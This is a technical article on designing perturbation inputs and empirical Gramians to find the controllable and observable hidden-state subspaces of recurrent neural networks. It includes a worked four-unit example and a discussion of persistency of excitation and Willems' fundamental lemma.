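# Designing perturbation inputs for identifying subspaces of recurrent networks

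## What is to be found: controllable and observable subspaces of a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A trained network may have hundreds or thousands of hidden units, and an experimenter doesn't know beforehand which combinations of them respond to the input or which affect the output. To find out, the experimenter can add a small signal to the input or the hidden state, run the network again, and compare the two runs.

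System identification is the engineering discipline of building models of dynamical systems from recorded inputs and outputs. *Subspace Identification for Linear Systems*, by Van Overschee and De Moor, describes its use on a glass-tube production line. Engineers fed random-looking two-level signals into the line's two inputs, recorded the diameter and thickness of the tubes, and built a model from the input and output data alone. A controller designed using that model halved the variance of the diameter.

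A network's baseline run is its run without any disturbance. The probing signal is the signal that the experimenter adds (it is unrelated to a "linear probe", which is a classifier trained on activations). The perturbation response is the perturbed run minus the baseline run, in states or in outputs. Experimenters hope to use these responses to estimate which directions in hidden-state space inputs can reach and which can affect later outputs. Where to inject a probing signal, what shape to give it and how large to make it depend on these two sets of directions.

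### Linearising along a run

Write the network as a state update and a readout:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),  y(t) = G(h(t)),

where h is the hidden state, u the input and y the output. Now perturb a baseline run slightly. To first order, the perturbation δh obeys a linear rule:

δh(t+1) ≈ A(t) δh(t) + B(t) δu(t),  δy(t) ≈ C(t) δh(t).

A(t) and B(t) hold the partial derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state and the input, and C(t) holds those of the readout, all evaluated at step t of the baseline run. For the standard network h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t) + Uu(t) + b), the chain rule gives A(t) = D(t)W and B(t) = D(t)U, where D(t) is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes, 1 − hᵢ(t+1)². A unit with activation near zero has a slope close to one and passes on nearly all of the perturbation, while a saturated unit, with activation close to +1 or −1, passes on almost none because its slope is near zero.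 A, B and C therefore depend on the baseline run as well as the network, and in general they change from step to step.

They stay constant if the baseline run sits at a fixed point, a state that the update maps to itself, and most work on reverse engineering trained recurrent networks linearises there. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) computes the recurrent and input Jacobians (matrices of partial derivatives) at fixed points for zero input, and also treats points where the state barely moves as fixed points. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts its search from 10,000 hidden states that the network visited while classifying sentiment. It looks for points where the leftover drift is much smaller than the linear term, because the linear approximation is poor otherwise.

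The usual theoretical justification for linearising is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites. It states that near a hyperbolic fixed point, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation. For a step-by-step update, hyperbolic means that no eigenvalue of A has modulus exactly one. This condition is a problem for networks with long memory, which need a mode that neither grows nor decays.

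When the baseline moves, the time-varying theory applies. Islam and Bhadani (2026) work it out in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* for networks whose state follows a differential equation. Their rank tests are exact for the linearised system, but for the network itself they are only local indicators along the chosen trajectory. If the network has several basins of attraction, a full-rank result in one basin does not guarantee that any input can move the state into another. Islam and Bhadani also assume that the network is continuously differentiable, which some deployed networks are not.

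### Two subspaces and their strengths

Take A, B and C constant for now, with n hidden units, and start with no perturbation. After one step a probing signal has moved the state along the columns of B. After two steps it has moved it along the columns of B and AB, and so on. Powers beyond Aⁿ⁻¹ add no new directions, so the controllable subspace is the range of the controllability matrix

[B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B].

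To find the observable subspace, we keep the input unchanged and displace the state by δh. The outputs at successive steps then change by Cδh, CAδh, CA²δh and so on. Stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix, whose null space contains the displacements that never affect the output. The observable subspace is the orthogonal complement of this null space, which is the matrix's row space. Frazzoli (2011) notes in *Minimal Realizations* that A maps reachable states to reachable states and unobservable states to unobservable states. A perturbation that starts in either set therefore stays in it.

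Ordinary training does not guarantee that either subspace fills the whole state space. *Controllability-Constrained Deep Network Models for Enhanced Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) points out that the Jacobians of a learned model of a physical system need not form a controllable pair. It proposes adding a term to the training loss that penalises poor controllability.

Subspaces are all-or-nothing, and an experimenter also needs to know how strongly the input drives a direction. Gramians measure this. If every eigenvalue of A has modulus below one, the controllability Gramian P and the observability Gramian Q are the sums

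P = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + …,
Q = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (Aᵀ)²CᵀCA² + …,

and they solve the discrete Lyapunov equations

P = APAᵀ + BBᵀ,  Q = AᵀQA + CᵀC.

Along a moving baseline the first equation becomes a recursion, P(t+1) = A(t)P(t)A(t)ᵀ + B(t)B(t)ᵀ.

Large eigenvalues of P mark directions that are easy to reach, because the input energy depends on the inverse of P. In continuous time, *Kernel Methods for the Approximation of Some Key Quantities of Nonlinear Systems* (Bouvrie and Hamzi, 2012) gives the least input energy needed to reach a state x as ½xᵀP⁻¹x, and the output energy the system then produces from x as ½xᵀQx. In discrete time, with energy defined as a sum of squares, the factors of ½ drop out, so moving the state one unit along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ takes energy 1/λ. The paper also recalls that when white noise drives a stable linear system, the covariance of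 the states equals the controllability Gramian, P. Principal component analysis of hidden states under random input therefore estimates P but gives no information about Q.

### What input and output alone determine

An experimenter who sees only u and y can apply a single unit pulse at the input and record the output sequence CB, CAB, CA²B, …, whose terms are called the Markov parameters. The Hankel matrix of these parameters has CB in the corner, CAB along the next anti-diagonal, and so on. It equals the observability matrix times the controllability matrix. By a theorem in *State-Space Realization* (2008), its rank is at most n, and equals n if the system is both controllable and observable and the matrix has enough rows and columns.

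Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between a linear system's input and output determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, attributed several faulty stability analyses of his day to engineers overlooking this. Lall, in *Kalman canonical form*, gives a two-state example in which one state grows like e²ᵗ under the slightest input but has no effect on the output.

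Input-output data don't determine the original coordinates of even the controllable and observable part of a network. Van Overschee and De Moor recover the order of the system from data, but they recover the matrices A, B and C only up to a similarity transformation, an arbitrary invertible change of basis. Input-output data can therefore show that a network behaves like a two-state system, but finding which hidden units carry those two states requires recording hidden states or injecting inputs into them. The ambiguity is worse when the matrices vary over time, because, as Kalman noted, one realisation of an impulse response may then be stable and another unstable.

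### A four-unit network

The following small network is simple enough to check by hand. A prime marks the next step.

h1′ = tanh(0.9h1 + 0.2h2 + 0.1h4)
h2′ = tanh(0.5h2 + u)
h3′ = tanh(0.8h3 + u)
h4′ = tanh(0.7h4)
y = h1

With zero input, the zero state is a fixed point, and every tanh has slope one there. The linearisation is

```
    | 0.9  0.2  0    0.1 |       | 0 |
A = | 0    0.5  0    0   |   B = | 1 |   C = | 1  0  0  0 |
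    | 0    0    0.8  0   |       | 1 |
    | 0    0    0    0.7 |       | 0 |
```

The first columns of the controllability matrix are

B = (0, 1, 1, 0), AB = (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0), A²B = (0.28, 0.25, 0.64, 0).

They are linearly independent, and the fourth entry is zero in all of them. The controllable subspace therefore consists of all states with h4 = 0, and has dimension three. The rows of the observability matrix begin

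C = (1, 0, 0, 0), CA = (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.1), CA² = (0.81, 0.28, 0, 0.16).

Here the third entry is always zero because h3 feeds only into itself. The input reaches h3 immediately, but h3 never affects the output. In contrast, h4 affects the output through h1, but no input can change h4.

| Unit | Can the input reach it? | Can it affect the output? | Diagonal entry of P | Diagonal entry of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
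| h1 | yes | yes | 0.740 | 5.263 |
| h2 | yes | yes | 1.333 | 0.740 |
| h3 | yes | no | 2.778 | 0 |
| h4 | no | yes | 0 | 0.455 |

Only h1 and h2 lie in both subspaces, so the input-output behaviour should have order two. The Markov parameters confirm it. They run 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.302, 0.2968, …, with the closed form ½(0.9ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ) for k = 0, 1, 2, …, in which the decay rates of h3 and h4 (0.8 and 0.7) do not appear. The 2×2 Hankel matrix has rows (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.28) and determinant −0.04, hence rank two. The 3×3 matrix has rows

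(0, 0.2, 0.28), (0.2, 0.28, 0.302), (0.28, 0.302, 0.2968),

and its third row is exactly 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first. The rank is still two, and larger Hankel matrices do not raise it, because every later Markov parameter follows from the two before it by the same rule.

The eigenvalues of the Gramian P measure how easily the input can reach each direction, and they are about 4.13, 0.69, 0.029 and 0. The easiest direction to reach is (0.27, 0.51, 0.82, 0), and h3 accounts for two thirds of its squared weight. The hardest reachable direction raises h1 and h2 while lowering h3. It is hard to reach because the input pushes h2 and h3 the same way, so only a carefully timed sequence can move them in opposite directions. A unit step in this direction takes about 144 times as much input energy as a unit step in the easiest one. Three of the four dimensions are controllable in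 the strict sense, but a noisy experiment might well detect only two.

These numbers all come from the baseline run, with the input at zero. If the input is held at 1 instead, h2 settles near 0.895, where the tanh has slope 0.199, so a small change in u moves h2 only a fifth as far as before. The two subspaces stay the same in this network, because they follow from its wiring, but the Gramians shrink. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) reports that saturation also lowered controllability in small feedforward networks linearised at different inputs, and that it shifted the dominant internal direction to other neurons.

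### Choosing a hidden-state intervention

Adding any amount to h3 in the four-unit network, or deleting it, does not change the output. But someone who wants to change the network's behaviour by editing its hidden state might choose h3 if they start from recorded activity. Under white-noise input, the first principal component of the linearised network carries 85% of the variance of the hidden state and consists mostly of h3, and a classifier could decode recent inputs from h3 quite well.

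The unit h4 stays at zero in any run that starts from zero, so it looks dead in the records, and ablating it (setting it to zero) changes nothing. Injecting a unit displacement into h4, however, makes the linearised output deviate by 0.1, 0.16 and 0.193 over the first three steps, with a peak of 0.211 after five. This effect may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network, but it provides no evidence about how the network computes, because no input puts the network into such a state.

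An intervention meant to act through the network's ordinary computation has to lie in both the controllable and observable subspaces, whose intersection here is the plane of h1 and h2. The Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, measure controllability and observability jointly. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (Chahine, Rus and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large value marks a direction that the input drives strongly and that strongly affects the output. For the four-unit network, the values are about 2.36, 0.39, 0 and 0.

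Trained networks seldom have exact zeros, but the mismatch between activity and influence can still be large. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, applied the idea to feedforward image classifiers, with layers in place of time steps. They estimated reachability from the covariance of activations and observability from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the hidden states. In a network with 1,024 hidden units trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, they counted 277 directions that met both criteria. A new network with layers of the reduced widths reached 95.45% accuracy, against 96.60% for the original. Because they trained the smaller network from scratch, this result is stronger evidence that 277 units suffice for the task than that the large network uses the 277 directions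 they counted.

### Why probe at all

An obvious objection to all experiments of this kind is that anyone who has a network's weights can compute A(t), B(t) and C(t) directly. Automatic differentiation, which already computes gradients for training, can compute the product A(t)v for any direction v, exact up to rounding, without forming the matrix. Applying it repeatedly to the columns of B gives the successive columns of the controllability matrix. A backward pass from an output gives the rows of the observability matrix in the same way. Moon obtains his Jacobians like this, with no perturbation experiment. For a linear state-space layer, a recurrent layer whose state update has no nonlinearity, even the baseline run is unnecessary. Chahine and colleagues get A, B and C from the weights, solve the two Lyapunov equations for the exact Gramians, and use these to shrink the layer during training.

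The objection is correct when the network is smooth, its weights are available and the question concerns infinitesimal perturbations. Differentiation then gives the same matrices as a probing signal, without the curvature error that a large signal adds or the rounding error that a small one adds. Probing is better kept for the cases that differentiation does not cover.

The clearest of these is a network without accessible weights or gradients, such as a model behind a remote interface or one compiled onto a chip. We can study it only through input-output experiments, which have the limits that Kalman found. In the four-unit network, these experiments would reveal a two-state system with decay rates 0.9 and 0.5 but would not detect h3 and h4.

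Sometimes the experimenter can also record part of the hidden state. The recorded units then act as additional outputs and add rows to C. Recording h3 along with y raises the order of the measured system from two to three. But h3 is observable only through the recording and still doesn't affect the network's real output. The experimenter needs to treat the rows for recorded units separately from the readout rows. Otherwise, the estimated observable subspace will include directions that don't affect that output.

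Full access to the weights does not remove the need for probing for interventions of finite size. A derivative describes the limit of small perturbations, but people who steer a network usually add something large enough to change what it does. If the four-unit network receives a single input pulse of size 1, the linear model predicts an output of 0.2 two steps later, but the actual output is tanh(0.2 × tanh(1)), about 0.151, roughly a quarter lower. The weights make it possible to compute the true response, but only by running the perturbed network, which is a probing experiment.

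Derivatives are of no use when a network has hard switches or quantisation. Suppose the four-unit network stores its hidden state rounded to the nearest 0.01. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation returns zero for every product. Many software packages can substitute the derivative of the unrounded network, but that is a different network. An input pulse of 0.02 moves h2 by 0.02, but its contribution of 0.004 to h1 rounds to zero, so the output does not change. A pulse of 0.2 gives an output of 0.04 two steps later, as the linear model predicts. The size of the pulse therefore determines whether the input affects this network's output at all.

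## Where to inject the perturbation, and around which run

The controllable and observable subspaces need separate experiments. The experimenter finds the controllable subspace, the directions that inputs can reach, by perturbing the input and recording the hidden state. Finding the observable subspace, the directions that affect the output, requires perturbing the hidden state and recording the output. For a linear system, Bouvrie and Hamzi send an impulse into each input in turn for the first experiment and start the system from each unit vector in turn for the second.

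In the linearised four-unit network, a pulse of size 1 at the input produces a sequence of states that form the columns of the controllability matrix. Displacing one unit by 1 produces a sequence of outputs that form that unit's column of the observability matrix. The column for h3 is zero.

| Disturb | Record | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| input | output | a two-state system with decay rates 0.9 and 0.5 |
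| input | hidden state | h1, h2 and h3 |
| each hidden unit | output | h1, h2 and h4 |
| each hidden unit | hidden state | the whole matrix A, one column per run |

No choice of signal can make h4 appear in the first row, because no input changes h4. If h4 starts at zero, raising the h4-to-h1 weight from 0.1 to 100 would leave every such record unchanged. If h4 starts at some other value, it contributes equally to the baseline and perturbed runs, so subtraction removes its contribution, apart from a slight change in the slope of h1's tanh.

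Injecting into a hidden unit adds a column to B, just as recording one adds a row to C. An experimenter can reach h4 by injecting into it, but the network's real input still can't, so the injected columns need to be recorded separately from the real input's columns.

### Empirical Gramians

Neither experiment has to stop at a list of directions. Lall, Marsden and Glavaski (1999), in *Empirical Model Reduction of Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, introduced a way of building Gramians from simulated responses, and used them to shrink nonlinear models. For a linear system their method reduces to balanced truncation, which drops the states with small Hankel singular values. The journal version, *A subspace approach to balanced truncation* (2002), allows data from physical experiments as well as simulations. The usual software is emgr, an open-source package, and Himpe (2018), in *emgr*, sets out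 the construction it uses:

1. Choose a steady state and the constant input that holds the system there.
2. Choose the directions. These are the unit vectors, one for each input channel and one for each state variable.
3. Choose the signs. The original method allowed any set of rotations of the directions, but emgr keeps only plus and minus.
4. Choose the scales, which are the sizes of the disturbances.
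5. For every combination, run the system, subtract an offset such as the steady state, and divide by the scale. Multiply the resulting responses together, sum over time, and average over signs and scales.

In discrete time, let δhₖᵢ be the state response to a pulse of signed size cₖ in input channel i, and δyₗᵢ the output response to displacing unit i by dₗ. With K signed pulse sizes and L signed displacements, the empirical Gramians are

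P̂ = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ (1/cₖ²) Σₜ δhₖᵢ(t) δhₖᵢ(t)ᵀ,
Q̂ᵢⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ (1/dₗ²) Σₜ δyₗᵢ(t)ᵀ δyₗⱼ(t).

For a stable linear system, these equal the exact Gramians. A pulse of size c in channel i produces the states c·Aᵗbᵢ, where bᵢ is the i-th column of B. Multiplying each state by its own transpose and dividing by c² gives Aᵗbᵢbᵢᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵗ, which doesn't depend on the pulse's size or sign. Since the products bᵢbᵢᵀ add up to BBᵀ, summing over channels and time gives P. Averaging over K doesn't change the result, because the copies are identical. Displacing unit i by d produces the outputs d·CAᵗeᵢ, where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector. The product of responses i and j, divided by d², is entry (i, j) of (Aᵀ)ᵗCᵀCAᵗ, and summing over time gives entry (i, j) of Q.

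The general version, described in *A Unified Software Framework for Empirical Gramians* (Himpe and Ohlberger, 2013), displaces the state along rotated unit vectors and rotates the resulting matrix back. The rotation cancels in a linear system but can change the result in a nonlinear one, because disturbing units one at a time never tests how two of them act together. Himpe and Ohlberger concede that using only positive and negative displacements of each unit may miss some of the dynamics of interrelated states.

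The runs used for P̂ and Q̂ also give a third matrix, the cross Gramian, which comes from multiplying state responses by output responses. For a linear system it is the sum of AᵗBCAᵗ over all t, and it requires as many outputs as inputs. In the four-unit network, its nonzero eigenvalues are 2.36 and −0.39, and their magnitudes are the network's Hankel singular values.

The equality with the exact Gramians holds only if the runs are long enough for the response to die out. In the four-unit network, 20 steps capture 98.5% of h1's entry in Q. A unit with a decay rate of 0.99 would need about 210 steps to capture the same share.

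The choice of offset causes a larger error. The original method subtracts each response's average over time, which is harmless only in the limit of very long runs. Over 20 steps, subtracting the average reduces h1's entry from 5.19 to 1.33. Subtracting the baseline run, as in the definition of the perturbation response, avoids this error.

### What emgr offers

The *emgr* source code (Himpe, 2021) includes four inputs besides the impulse: a step; a sinc pulse, which is a smooth alternative to the impulse; a chirp, which sweeps through a range of frequencies; and a pseudo-random binary sequence, here of zeros and ones. The step was a late addition, which Himpe (2022) explains by its usefulness for models of gas networks. Any of these inputs can be useful for model reduction, but only the impulse gives the controllability Gramian exactly. A step held at 1 takes the linearised four-unit network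 towards the state (4, 2, 5, 0), and that direction dominates the sum as the run gets longer.

*Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (Himpe, 2020) advises choosing perturbation scales that reflect the operating region, the range of inputs and states in which the system works. The package can't determine that range, and its documentation, *Model Reduction Software*, gives a default scale of 1 for both inputs and states. In a tanh network, 1 is as far as a unit can move from zero. Displacing h1 by 1 leaves it at tanh(0.9) ≈ 0.72 one step later, whereas the linear model predicts 0.9.

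The package is also written for differential equations, but most recurrent networks update in discrete steps. Users can replace its solver with a routine that applies the network's update.

### A fixed point as the baseline

The simplest baseline for a recurrent network is a fixed point, where a pulse has the same effect whenever it arrives and the linear theory applies directly. Moon linearises feedforward networks, which are simpler still because they have no recurrence. A is therefore zero, so the controllability Gramian reduces to BBᵀ, and each diagonal entry is the squared sensitivity of one hidden unit to the input.

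Empirical Gramians extend this analysis to larger disturbances around the fixed point. Singh and Hahn write in *On the Use of Empirical Gramians for Controllability and Observability Analysis* that these Gramians can represent a nonlinear system over an operating region more accurately than Gramians of the linearised system do. However, Himpe warns that the method gives workable results only if the operating region contains a single steady state. This restriction is awkward for trained recurrent networks, because one that stores a memory may well use several steady states.

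A single memory unit, h′ = tanh(2h), shows the problem. It has stable fixed points near ±0.957. From the upper one, a displacement of −0.5 dies away, but a displacement of −1 carries the unit past zero, and it settles at the lower fixed point, 1.915 below its baseline. Every further step then adds about 3.67 to the sum in Q̂, so the entry keeps growing for as long as the recording continues. Such a response is evidence of a second basin of attraction and should not be included in a Gramian.

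### A task run as the baseline

A network doing its task is seldom at rest, and its response to a disturbance depends on when the disturbance arrives. *Empirical Differential Gramians for Nonlinear Model Reduction* (Kawano and Scherpen, 2019) therefore takes an arbitrary trajectory as the baseline and uses the variational system, the linear time-varying system that describes small perturbations around that trajectory. An impulse into each input of this system gives a differential reachability Gramian, and a unit displacement of each state gives a differential observability Gramian. Both Gramians are specific to the trajectory and time interval, so a different run of the same network will generally give different ones. An earlier construction, in *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems* (Condon and Ivanov, 2006), likewise builds on the theory of linear time-varying systems.

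The variational system requires derivatives. To avoid computing them, Kawano and Scherpen run the original system twice, once undisturbed and once with a disturbance of size s, and divide the difference between the runs by s. They tested the method on an electrical circuit of resistors and inductors, so their results don't show how well it works on trained networks.

One of their conditions, that B is constant, fails for the standard tanh network, where B changes with the slopes. The impulse experiment needs this condition to give the reachability Gramian because a single impulse samples B only at the moment it arrives. Suppose the baseline input to the four-unit network is 2 at step 0 and zero afterwards. At step 0, h2 is nearly saturated, so a small pulse moves it by only 0.07 times the size of the pulse. For a pulse at step 1, the factor is 0.80. Pulsing only at step 0 would therefore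 underestimate the input's effect on h2 by a factor of eleven.

A change of coordinates repairs this. Instead of the activations, record the pre-activations z(t) = Wh(t) + Uu(t) + b, the sums that enter the tanh. They follow the rule

z(t) = W tanh(z(t−1)) + Uu(t) + b,

in which the input enters through the constant matrix U. The resulting Gramian then describes pre-activations.

Even with B constant, the forward experiment may not be the right one, because it shows where a disturbance at the start of the interval travels afterwards. Someone who wants to intervene at step T needs to know which directions inputs at all earlier steps could have produced by then. Kawano and Scherpen define a differential controllability Gramian that covers inputs before a chosen time, and its inverse gives the least input energy needed to produce a given perturbation at that time. The recursion for P(t) along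 a moving baseline is its discrete counterpart. Measuring P(T) with pulses takes a new run for every earlier step and every input channel. It takes less computation to add fresh white noise to the input in each of many runs and compute the covariance of the perturbation responses at step T, which estimates P(T) multiplied by the noise variance.

### Averaging over many runs

A Gramian for one run may be peculiar to that run, so one option is to average the Gramians of many runs. Kawano and Scherpen suggest this as a way to get a single set of coordinates for several trajectories. Himpe justifies a similar average, over different settings of a system's parameters, by noting that adding two Gramians is the same as joining the two recordings end to end and computing one Gramian from them.

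But this also means that a direction strong in either recording will be strong in the joint one. The controllable subspace of the average contains every direction reachable in any of the contexts and all combinations of those directions, including ones that no single context allows.

Averaging P and Q separately is worse, because the average can pair reachability in one context with observability in another. For example, in a chain of three tanh units, the input drives a, a drives b, b drives c, and c is the output. All weights are 1, and each unit's slope is 1 unless it saturates, when its slope is 0. In context 1 a strong bias saturates c, so the input reaches a and b but neither affects the output. In context 2 the bias saturates a instead, so the input reaches none of the units, although displacing a or b would change the output.

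| | Diagonal of P (a, b, c) | Diagonal of Q (a, b, c) | Hankel singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Context 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average of P and of Q | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The input has no small-signal effect on the output in either context, yet the averages indicate two directions that carry the input to the output. The cross Gramian avoids this error if it is computed for each context and then averaged, because its products pair responses from the same context. However, it can miss a real effect if b raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, since the two contributions have opposite signs and may cancel.

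Hamadouche and Hussain use the activation covariance for reachability. This is also an average over examples, but without any disturbance. It includes the differences between baseline runs, which may be far larger than the effects of a small disturbance, and it merges contexts in the same way.

It is safer to compute P and Q separately for each context, find the directions that matter in each, and then compare them. Averaging across runs makes sense when their subspaces already agree.

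### Tokens and states that never occur

So far the input has been a number that can change by a small amount. A network that reads text instead receives tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that serves as its input u. Swapping one token for another changes u by the difference between their embeddings, and the experimenter can't make that change smaller.

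The experimenter can instead add a small vector to the embedding or disturb the hidden state. Both make linear analysis possible, but they give the network inputs or states that no text produces.

If a network reads 27 characters through 64-dimensional embeddings, the differences between those embeddings span at most 26 dimensions. Random noise added to an embedding excites all 64, so an experimenter may count as reachable some directions that no text could reach, even to first order. Moving the embedding only towards other tokens, such as one per cent of the way from "a" to "b", avoids this error. The network still never receives such a blended embedding from text. With tens of thousands of tokens, the differences probably span the whole embedding space, in which case random noise no longer causes this error.

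Injecting into the hidden state is riskier, because training evaluates a network only at the states it visits. Two networks can behave the same at all of those states and still respond differently to a push away from them. The four-unit network is an extreme case, since the weight from h4 to h1 could have any value without changing any ordinary run. Making the push smaller does not help, because its direction still leads away from the visited states.

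An experimenter can reduce the risk by displacing the hidden state along differences between states recorded at the same step of real runs, by no more than the size of those differences. Replacing the whole state with one recorded in another run guarantees a state that the network has visited, but the change is no longer small. For someone who plans to steer the network by adding a vector to its hidden state, the response to that vector matters even if the resulting state never occurs naturally.

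### How many runs

With one scale, emgr by default makes two runs per direction, one for each sign, which cancels part of the error from curvature. The four-unit network therefore needs two runs for the controllability Gramian and eight for the observability Gramian. Kawano and Scherpen use one run per direction plus a shared baseline. With n states and m inputs, that is n + m + 1 runs, or six for this network.

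For a network with 4,096 hidden units and a 512-dimensional embedding, their count is 4,609 runs and emgr's is 9,216. Using four scales raises emgr's to 36,864. These counts are for a single baseline. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, and the number of runs is tolerable for a small network. It is much less tolerable for a model behind a remote interface, or when every context needs its own Gramians.

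Random directions help a great deal in identifying the controllable subspace, because each run records complete hidden states, which lie in that subspace. If the subspace has 50 dimensions, somewhat more than 50 varied state vectors are enough to span it, and a few runs with random signals on all 512 channels can provide them.

They help less with the observable subspace, because the recording there is at the output and the unknown directions are on the side of the disturbance. Displacing the linearised four-unit network along (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the output

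y(k) = 2·0.9ᵏ − ½·0.5ᵏ − ½·0.7ᵏ.

Three decay rates appear in this one run, which establishes that the observable subspace has three dimensions, but not that h3 is the unit left out. If the experimenter records only outputs, k displacements in a network of n units leave n − k directions untested. Random displacements can also estimate the trace of Q, which is the total strength of observation. If each unit is displaced by +1 or −1 at random, the mean summed squared output response equals the trace. But locating the subspace from outputs alone takes about n displacements.

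There are two ways around this. One, which Himpe uses for linear systems, is to compute the observability Gramian by running the dual system, which uses the transposes of A and C. This takes one run per output instead of one per state. The equivalent in a trained network is a backward pass, so this method requires gradients.

The other approach works without gradients if the experimenter can record and displace the hidden state. The Hankel singular values depend on Q only within the controllable subspace, so the experimenter can first disturb the input to find the leading reachable directions, then displace the hidden state only along those. If the 4,096-unit network has 50 such directions, this takes 50 displacement runs and a baseline instead of more than 4,000 runs. It misses directions like h4, but that doesn't matter for studying how the input affects the output. The cut-off needs care,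 because a direction that the input barely reaches may still strongly affect the output.

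## Persistency of excitation

Persistency of excitation is a test of whether an input signal varies enough to identify the system it drives. A constant input, for example, brings a stable linear system to rest at one state, after which the recording repeats the same input and output values. Many different systems would produce the same recording.

The theory assumes that A, B and C are constant, so for a recurrent network it applies to small perturbations around a fixed point.

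### Two definitions

Write the T samples of the input as u(0), …, u(T−1). Their Hankel matrix of depth k is

```
u(0)     u(1)    …   u(T−k)
u(1)     u(2)    …   u(T−k+1)
 …
u(k−1)   u(k)    …   u(T−1)
```

A signal u(1), …, u(T) is persistently exciting of order k if the matrix whose columns are its windows of k consecutive inputs has full row rank. This means that no fixed linear relation connects k consecutive inputs throughout the recording. A constant has order 1, because u(t+1) = u(t). A sine wave of frequency ω has order 2, because u(t+2) = 2cos(ω)u(t+1) − u(t). If the recording is long enough, each further sine wave at a new frequency adds 2 to the order and a constant adds 1. With m input channels, each input is a vector of m numbers, so the matrix has km rows and T−k+1 columns. Full row rank therefore requires T ≥ k(m+1) − 1.

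An older definition uses an average over an endless recording. Stack k consecutive inputs into a vector, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over time:

R = lim (1/N) Σₜ uₖ(t)uₖ(t)ᵀ as N → ∞.

The signal is persistently exciting of order k if R exists and is nonsingular. *Consistency analysis of subspace identification methods based on a linear regression approach* (Knudsen, 2001) relies on this property to prove that estimates converge as the recording gets longer.

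The two definitions disagree about an impulse. In the average, an impulse contributes a fixed amount to the sum while N grows without limit, so R is zero and the impulse excites nothing persistently. But an impulse with k−1 zeros on each side has order k by the Hankel definition. For k = 5 the matrix is

```
0  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  1  0
0  0  1  0  0
0  1  0  0  0
1  0  0  0  0
```

and its rank is five. The zeros are essential. If the impulse comes first and eight zeros follow it, only the first column is nonzero and the order is 1.

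This matrix also lets us find the order of random signals. Yang and Lee (2026), in *A note on input signal generators*, consider 2k−1 random samples, whose depth-k Hankel matrix is square. Its determinant is a polynomial in the samples. This polynomial is nonzero for the impulse, so it can vanish only on a set of volume zero, and independent samples from a uniform distribution therefore have order k with probability one. The argument does not cover signals with only two levels. For example, nine coin flips can all come up heads, which gives a constant signal.

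The average is useful when a long recording has to cancel out noise, while the Hankel definition tests whether a finite, noise-free recording contains enough variety. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) gives an intermediate definition, which requires every window of some fixed length to contain at least a set amount of excitation in every direction. This definition applies to vectors of recent inputs and outputs. An impulse into a stable system does not satisfy it, because the later windows contain almost no excitation.

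Oveissi and Goel's main result is that estimates can converge to the true values even when the amplitude of the excitation tends to zero. To achieve this, they add noise to the input and reduce the noise's amplitude as the estimates become more certain, but more slowly than the uncertainty falls. The Hankel definition is the natural one for a trained network, where a run is finite and usually free of noise.

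### The fundamental lemma

Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor (2005) proved a result that control engineers call the fundamental lemma. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, state it for a controllable system with n states and m inputs. If the input is persistently exciting of order n+L, every input-output trajectory of length L that the system can produce is a linear combination of the length-L windows in the recording. By the count above, this takes at least

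T ≥ (n+L)(m+1) − 1

samples. An experimenter with such a recording can predict the response to any other input of length L without estimating A, B or C.

A starting state and L inputs, n + Lm numbers in total, determine a trajectory of length L. Each recorded window supplies one such list of numbers. If the recorded lists span all n + Lm dimensions, any other starting state and input sequence is a linear combination of them, and by linearity its output is the same combination of the recorded outputs. It remains to show that the lists span all the dimensions.

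Suppose that they don't. Then some fixed relation holds between the state at the start of each window and the inputs in it. With one input channel it has the form

v(0)u(t) + … + v(L−1)u(t+L−1) + wᵀh(t) = 0 for every window.

The relation also holds one step later. Replacing h(t+1) by Ah(t) + Bu(t) in this later relation gives a relation between h(t) and L+1 inputs. Repeating this for each of the first n later steps gives n+1 relations, including the original, with state terms wᵀh(t), wᵀAh(t) and so on up to wᵀAⁿh(t). By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A, so the state terms cancel in some weighted sum of the relations. In the two-state part of the four-unit network, the weights are 0.45, −1.4 and 1.

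The remaining relation involves only n+L consecutive inputs. An input that is persistently exciting of order n+L satisfies no nontrivial relation of this kind, so all the coefficients must be zero. The coefficient of the latest input is v(L−1), so v(L−1) is zero. Working backwards through the earlier inputs, we find that the other entries of v are zero, and then that wᵀB, wᵀAB and so on up to wᵀAⁿ⁻¹B are zero. So w is orthogonal to the controllable subspace. For a controllable system this is the whole state space, so w is also zero and the original relation was trivial.

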